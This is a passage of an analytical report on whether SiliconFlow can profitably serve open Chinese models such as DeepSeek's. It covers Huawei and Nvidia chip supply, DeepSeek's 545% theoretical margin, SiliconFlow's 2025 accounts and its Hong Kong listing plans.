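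That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of the range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's data page *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100s by early 2028. Comparing the largest sites doesn't measure the gap between the countries, since each has many others. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

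Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make about 6 million. Nvidia's B300 also has about seven times the arithmetic capacity of Huawei's Ascend 950. Nvidia would therefore produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

That probably overstates the gap for serving models, because it counts arithmetic. Cunningham estimates that one B300 can do the inference work of three to five Ascend chips. If all Nvidia's chips were B300s, its output would therefore have about 12 to 20 times the inference capacity of Huawei's. Ascend's relative strength in inference narrows the gap, but most of it remains.

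Memory also limits how many chips Huawei can make. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and Chinese factories produce little of it. Epoch AI expects Chinese production to grow but still projects that Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028. A shortage could raise what SiliconFlow pays to rent chips or leave it with too few, even if its engine runs well on them.

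## DeepSeek's 545% figure and whether serving open models pays

Whether SiliconFlow can afford to rent chips depends on how much it earns from each one. On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published a very optimistic figure for the profit from serving V3 and R1, 545% of the cost. It compared one day's cost with the revenue the same traffic could in theory have earned. The same day Luchen Technology, a SiliconFlow competitor, announced it would stop serving DeepSeek's models. Its founder, You Yang, said the real costs were far higher than the theoretical ones.

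### How DeepSeek reached 545%

The figures cover the 24 hours ending on 28 February, as 智东西 (2025) reported. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800 chips. It assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each chip, which gives a daily cost of $87,072.

For the revenue, DeepSeek priced every token at R1's rates, which Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists:

| Tokens | Volume in one day | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue |
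|---|---|---|---|
| Input already in the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total was $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding the volumes. Subtracting the cost leaves $474,955, which is 545% of the cost. It is also about 85% of the revenue, which is the figure comparable to a gross margin.

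DeepSeek's actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the app and website were free, and developers paid less at off-peak hours, according to Baptista in *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* adds that DeepSeek would probably have received fewer requests if it had charged everyone R1's prices.

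Still, DeepSeek needed only 15% of the theoretical revenue to cover the rent. If its paid tokens had earned half of R1's prices on average, it would have had to charge for 31% of all tokens to cover that rent.

DeepSeek also moved some chips to research and training at night, when its customers needed fewer, and its cost figure included only the chips that were serving users. It used up to 278 servers at busy hours. Paying for all of them around the clock would have raised the cost to $106,752 and lowered the profit to 426% of cost. SiliconFlow doesn't train its own models, so it has less use for idle chips.

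The serving cost is separate from the roughly $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training V3, a sum that would pay for about 64 days of serving at the February rate. *DeepSeek, computing, and a victory for open-source over closed-source*, an unsigned Geopolitechs commentary, points out that this figure covers only the formal training run, not earlier research and experiments. SiliconFlow pays for neither the training run nor the earlier work.

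### Why Luchen stopped serving DeepSeek

Luchen had launched its R1 service on Huawei's Ascend chips in early February, with a free trial. A month later it gave customers a week's notice that the service would end and offered to refund their unused credit. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk reported that people close to the company gave cost as the reason.

You Yang had already estimated the cost of serving R1 in February. He assumed a supplier produced 100 billion output tokens a day and charged RMB16 per million, for revenue of RMB48 million a month. He thought this would take about 4,000 H800 servers costing RMB450 million a month, so the supplier would lose about RMB400 million. He put the cost with AMD chips at about RMB270 million. TMTPost's *Tech Giants Incur Hefty Loss by Integrating DeepSeek, Will the Model-as-a-Service Sustain?* gives sums that are ten times too high, which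 are corrected here.

You and DeepSeek differed most over how much one server can produce:

| | You's estimate | DeepSeek's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens a day | 100 billion | 168 billion |
| Servers | 4,000 | 227 |
| Output tokens a day per server | 25 million | 741 million |

Each of DeepSeek's servers produced about 30 times as many tokens as You had assumed. At that rate, 100 billion tokens a day would take about 135 servers. Even at the price You assumed for each server, they would cost about RMB15 million a month, well below the RMB48 million in revenue. His February estimate therefore applies to a supplier that hasn't learned to run the model efficiently. Many suppliers were in that position at the time, because DeepSeek had only just released its software for sending tokens between experts.

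You's objection to the 545% figure is harder to dismiss. He argued that DeepSeek's app and website kept its chips busy, while a company selling access to developers needs spare capacity for sudden rises in demand. He put this extra capacity at five times the normal amount. Paying for it would raise DeepSeek's cost to $522,432 a day, against theoretical revenue of $562,027. That would remove almost all the profit, and any discount or free use would probably turn the rest into a loss.

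The fivefold reserve is You's own estimate. A supplier with steady business customers would need less, and one with a few large customers who are all busy at the same hours might need a lot. His reasoning still applies to SiliconFlow, because it pays rent on spare chips and has no popular app to use them.

### Yuan's reply and the 40 servers

Yuan replied that whether a supplier makes money depends on its skill. SiliconFlow spent about two months in spring 2025 reproducing DeepSeek's large-scale expert parallelism, and he said this made performance dozens of times better.

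That large gain is plausible if SiliconFlow started from a basic setup. The gap between You's estimate and DeepSeek's servers was about thirtyfold. In the June 2025 test with Huawei, SiliconFlow's engineers helped run R1 at 84% of the output speed in DeepSeek's H800 benchmark, which is good evidence that they had learned the method. The test didn't include a comparison with SiliconFlow's earlier service, so it doesn't confirm the size of the gain.

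Yuan also gave an example of how the business could pay. A supplier rents 40 servers for RMB3 million to RMB4 million a month. If paying customers used the servers fully, the supplier would earn more than RMB10 million a month. It would therefore cover its rent by selling 30% to 40% of its capacity, or somewhat less if full use brings in well over RMB10 million.

Yuan's example assumes monthly revenue of RMB10 million from 40 servers, or RMB250,000 per server. DeepSeek's theoretical revenue works out at about RMB540,000 per server per month, so a supplier could be less than half as productive as DeepSeek and still match Yuan's example.

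The example is much more sensitive to prices. The table takes the middle of Yuan's range for rent, RMB3.5 million, and assumes RMB10 million in revenue at full use:

| Token prices | Monthly revenue at full use | Break-even utilization |
|---|---|---|
| As in Yuan's example | RMB10 million | 35% |
| 25% lower | RMB7.5 million | 47% |
| 50% lower | RMB5 million | 70% |
| 75% lower | RMB2.5 million | 140%, so it always loses money |

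Better engineering has the opposite effect. A supplier that doubles the number of tokens each server can produce can halve its prices and still break even at 35%. But its competitors can do the same, especially when DeepSeek publishes the software. Even a supplier that is skilled at expert parallelism still needs enough customers.

### SiliconFlow's results for 2025

SiliconFlow's listing application makes it possible to compare Yuan's argument with his own company's accounts. Revenue rose from RMB7.3 million in 2024 to RMB55.3 million in 2025, but gross margin fell from 39.4% to -24.0%. The breakdown by business comes from TMTPost's *被华为、阿里、美团追捧，这家「Token工厂」为何着急IPO？*:

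| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public cloud revenue | RMB1.1 million | RMB29.3 million |
| Public cloud gross margin | -271.6% | -119.0% |
| Installed software revenue | RMB6.3 million | RMB26.1 million |
| Installed software gross margin | 92.4% | 82.5% |
| Total gross margin | 39.4% | -24.0% |

The public cloud business includes pay-per-token access and reserved capacity. Its margin improved, but each yuan of revenue still cost SiliconFlow RMB2.19. The total gross margin fell because this loss-making business grew from 14.6% of revenue to 52.9%. If the mix of business had stayed the same as in 2024, SiliconFlow's total gross margin in 2025 would have been about 53%.

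Pay-per-token access probably did much worse than the cloud average. SiliconFlow told DoNews in July 2026 that its gross profit came mainly from reserved capacity and installed software, and most of its losses from pay-per-token access for smaller customers. If reserved capacity at least broke even in 2025, pay-per-token access brought in RMB14.3 million and cost at least about RMB49 million to run, or RMB3.40 for every yuan earned.

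These margins leave out the RMB54.2 million cost of the free-token vouchers SiliconFlow gave away, which it recorded as marketing. The application attributes the growth in marketing expenses mainly to the cost of computing used to attract early users, according to Eastmoney's *硅基流动赴港IPO备案申请状态显示为“已接收” 拟冲刺“AI Token工厂第一股* (2026). If SiliconFlow had counted the vouchers as a cost of the cloud service, it would have spent about RMB4 for every yuan of cloud revenue, and the cloud margin would have been about -304%.

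SiliconFlow had to rent chips to produce the free tokens, though companies often treat free samples as marketing and some of those users may pay later. The voucher expense nearly equals the RMB59.6 million of computing in its cost of revenue, so free use accounted for almost half of the computing in the two combined.

SiliconFlow's net loss for the year was RMB345 million, but this is a poor measure of whether serving models is profitable, because it includes RMB209 million of research and development spending, as well as share-based pay and charges linked to investors' rights. The cloud margin is a better measure, and it doesn't support Yuan's example as a description of his own business in 2025.

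### Idle chips or low prices?

SiliconFlow says its gross margin fell because it rented computing power ahead of demand and utilization was still rising. In Yuan's example, a supplier that, like SiliconFlow's cloud business, covered only 46% of its costs with revenue would be selling about 14% to 18% of its capacity. SiliconFlow's actual utilization could have been higher if it earned less per busy chip than that supplier.

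*The Toll Booth*, a China AI Dispatch newsletter, puts more of the blame on falling prices. DeepSeek and other developers have cut their prices, and SiliconFlow has to match them while the rent it pays for chips falls more slowly. DoNews cites an estimate by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, that average prices for using Chinese models have fallen by more than 90% since 2023.

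Larger rivals are also better able to sell tokens cheaply. Hu notes that Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu can bundle tokens with storage, databases and security. They can then make their profit elsewhere, while SiliconFlow has less to sell alongside its tokens.

A rough calculation suggests that low prices were not SiliconFlow's main problem in 2025. Its share of China's token supply implies that it handled about 36 trillion tokens that year. Counting free use, it spent about RMB3.10 on computing per million tokens and earned about RMB0.80 in cloud revenue. DeepSeek's disclosed cost was also about RMB0.80 per million, so at that cost SiliconFlow's cloud revenue would have roughly covered its computing.

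The comparison isn't exact, because SiliconFlow serves many smaller models, which are cheaper to run, and image models, whose costs may not track its token count. But its computing cost almost four times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Idle chips and inefficient software can explain that gap, but low prices can't. SiliconFlow also ran DeepSeek's models for part of the year before finishing its expert parallelism upgrade, so the annual figures probably understate how well it was doing by December.

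Price competition still matters because it determines how busy the chips have to be. It also helps explain the vouchers. When Tencent and others offered R1 for free, SiliconFlow had to offer something similar or risk losing users.

Yuan and You were therefore both partly right. A skilled supplier with enough paying customers could make money from DeepSeek's models at 2025 prices. SiliconFlow had much of the skill by mid-2025, but too few paying customers for the capacity it had rented.

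### Prices and funding in 2026

Prices both rose and fell in 2026. In June DeepSeek permanently cut the price of V4 Pro to a quarter of its earlier level, according to DoNews. If costs stayed the same, the supplier in Yuan's example could not break even after a cut that large. To offset such a cut, SiliconFlow would need its servers to produce about four times as many tokens for the same rent. It claims that its engine raises output three to five times, but its 2025 results already included some of that gain.

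Soon afterwards, China AI Dispatch reported that DeepSeek had told developers it would double its prices from mid-July at peak hours, which were 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. DeepSeek's higher daytime prices would let SiliconFlow charge more when its chips are busiest. They could also push some work into the night, when SiliconFlow has chips to spare, although DeepSeek's cheaper off-peak service would compete for that work.

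SiliconFlow calls its losses on pay-per-token access strategic and told DoNews that it can break even overall if those losses keep shrinking. It hopes that small customers will grow and move to its more profitable products. Revenue from reserved capacity grew sharply in 2025, which is some sign that this is happening. Installed software is weaker evidence, because its number of customers fell from 28 to 20 and its growth came mainly from selling more to existing customers.

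At the end of 2025 the company had about RMB272 million in cash and short-term deposits, enough for roughly 18 months at that year's rate of spending, according to 经济参考报's *硅基流动背负亏损冲刺港股IPO* (2026). Caixin's *模型服务商硅基流动完成近9亿元新融资 年内累计融资近29亿元* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the company had announced nearly RMB2.9 billion in new funding for the year.

SiliconFlow's plan to list on the stock market adds pressure to grow quickly. Cheng reports in *Surging users, widening losses, and leased compute* that the company applied under Chapter 18C of Hong Kong's listing rules as a "pre-commercial company". It expects to meet the revenue requirement for a commercial company, HK$250 million a year, by the end of 2026. To do so, it would have to roughly quadruple its 2025 revenue, and TMTPost expects much of the increase to come from the loss-making cloud business.

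SiliconFlow also needs to complete a filing with China's securities regulator before it can list. Eastmoney reported that on 30 October the regulator's website showed the filing as "received", with materials dated 19 October. This status means the review has begun but the regulator has not yet approved the listing. If SiliconFlow doesn't complete a qualifying listing by the end of 2030, early investors can require it to buy back their shares. The company valued this obligation at RMB499 million at the end of 2025.
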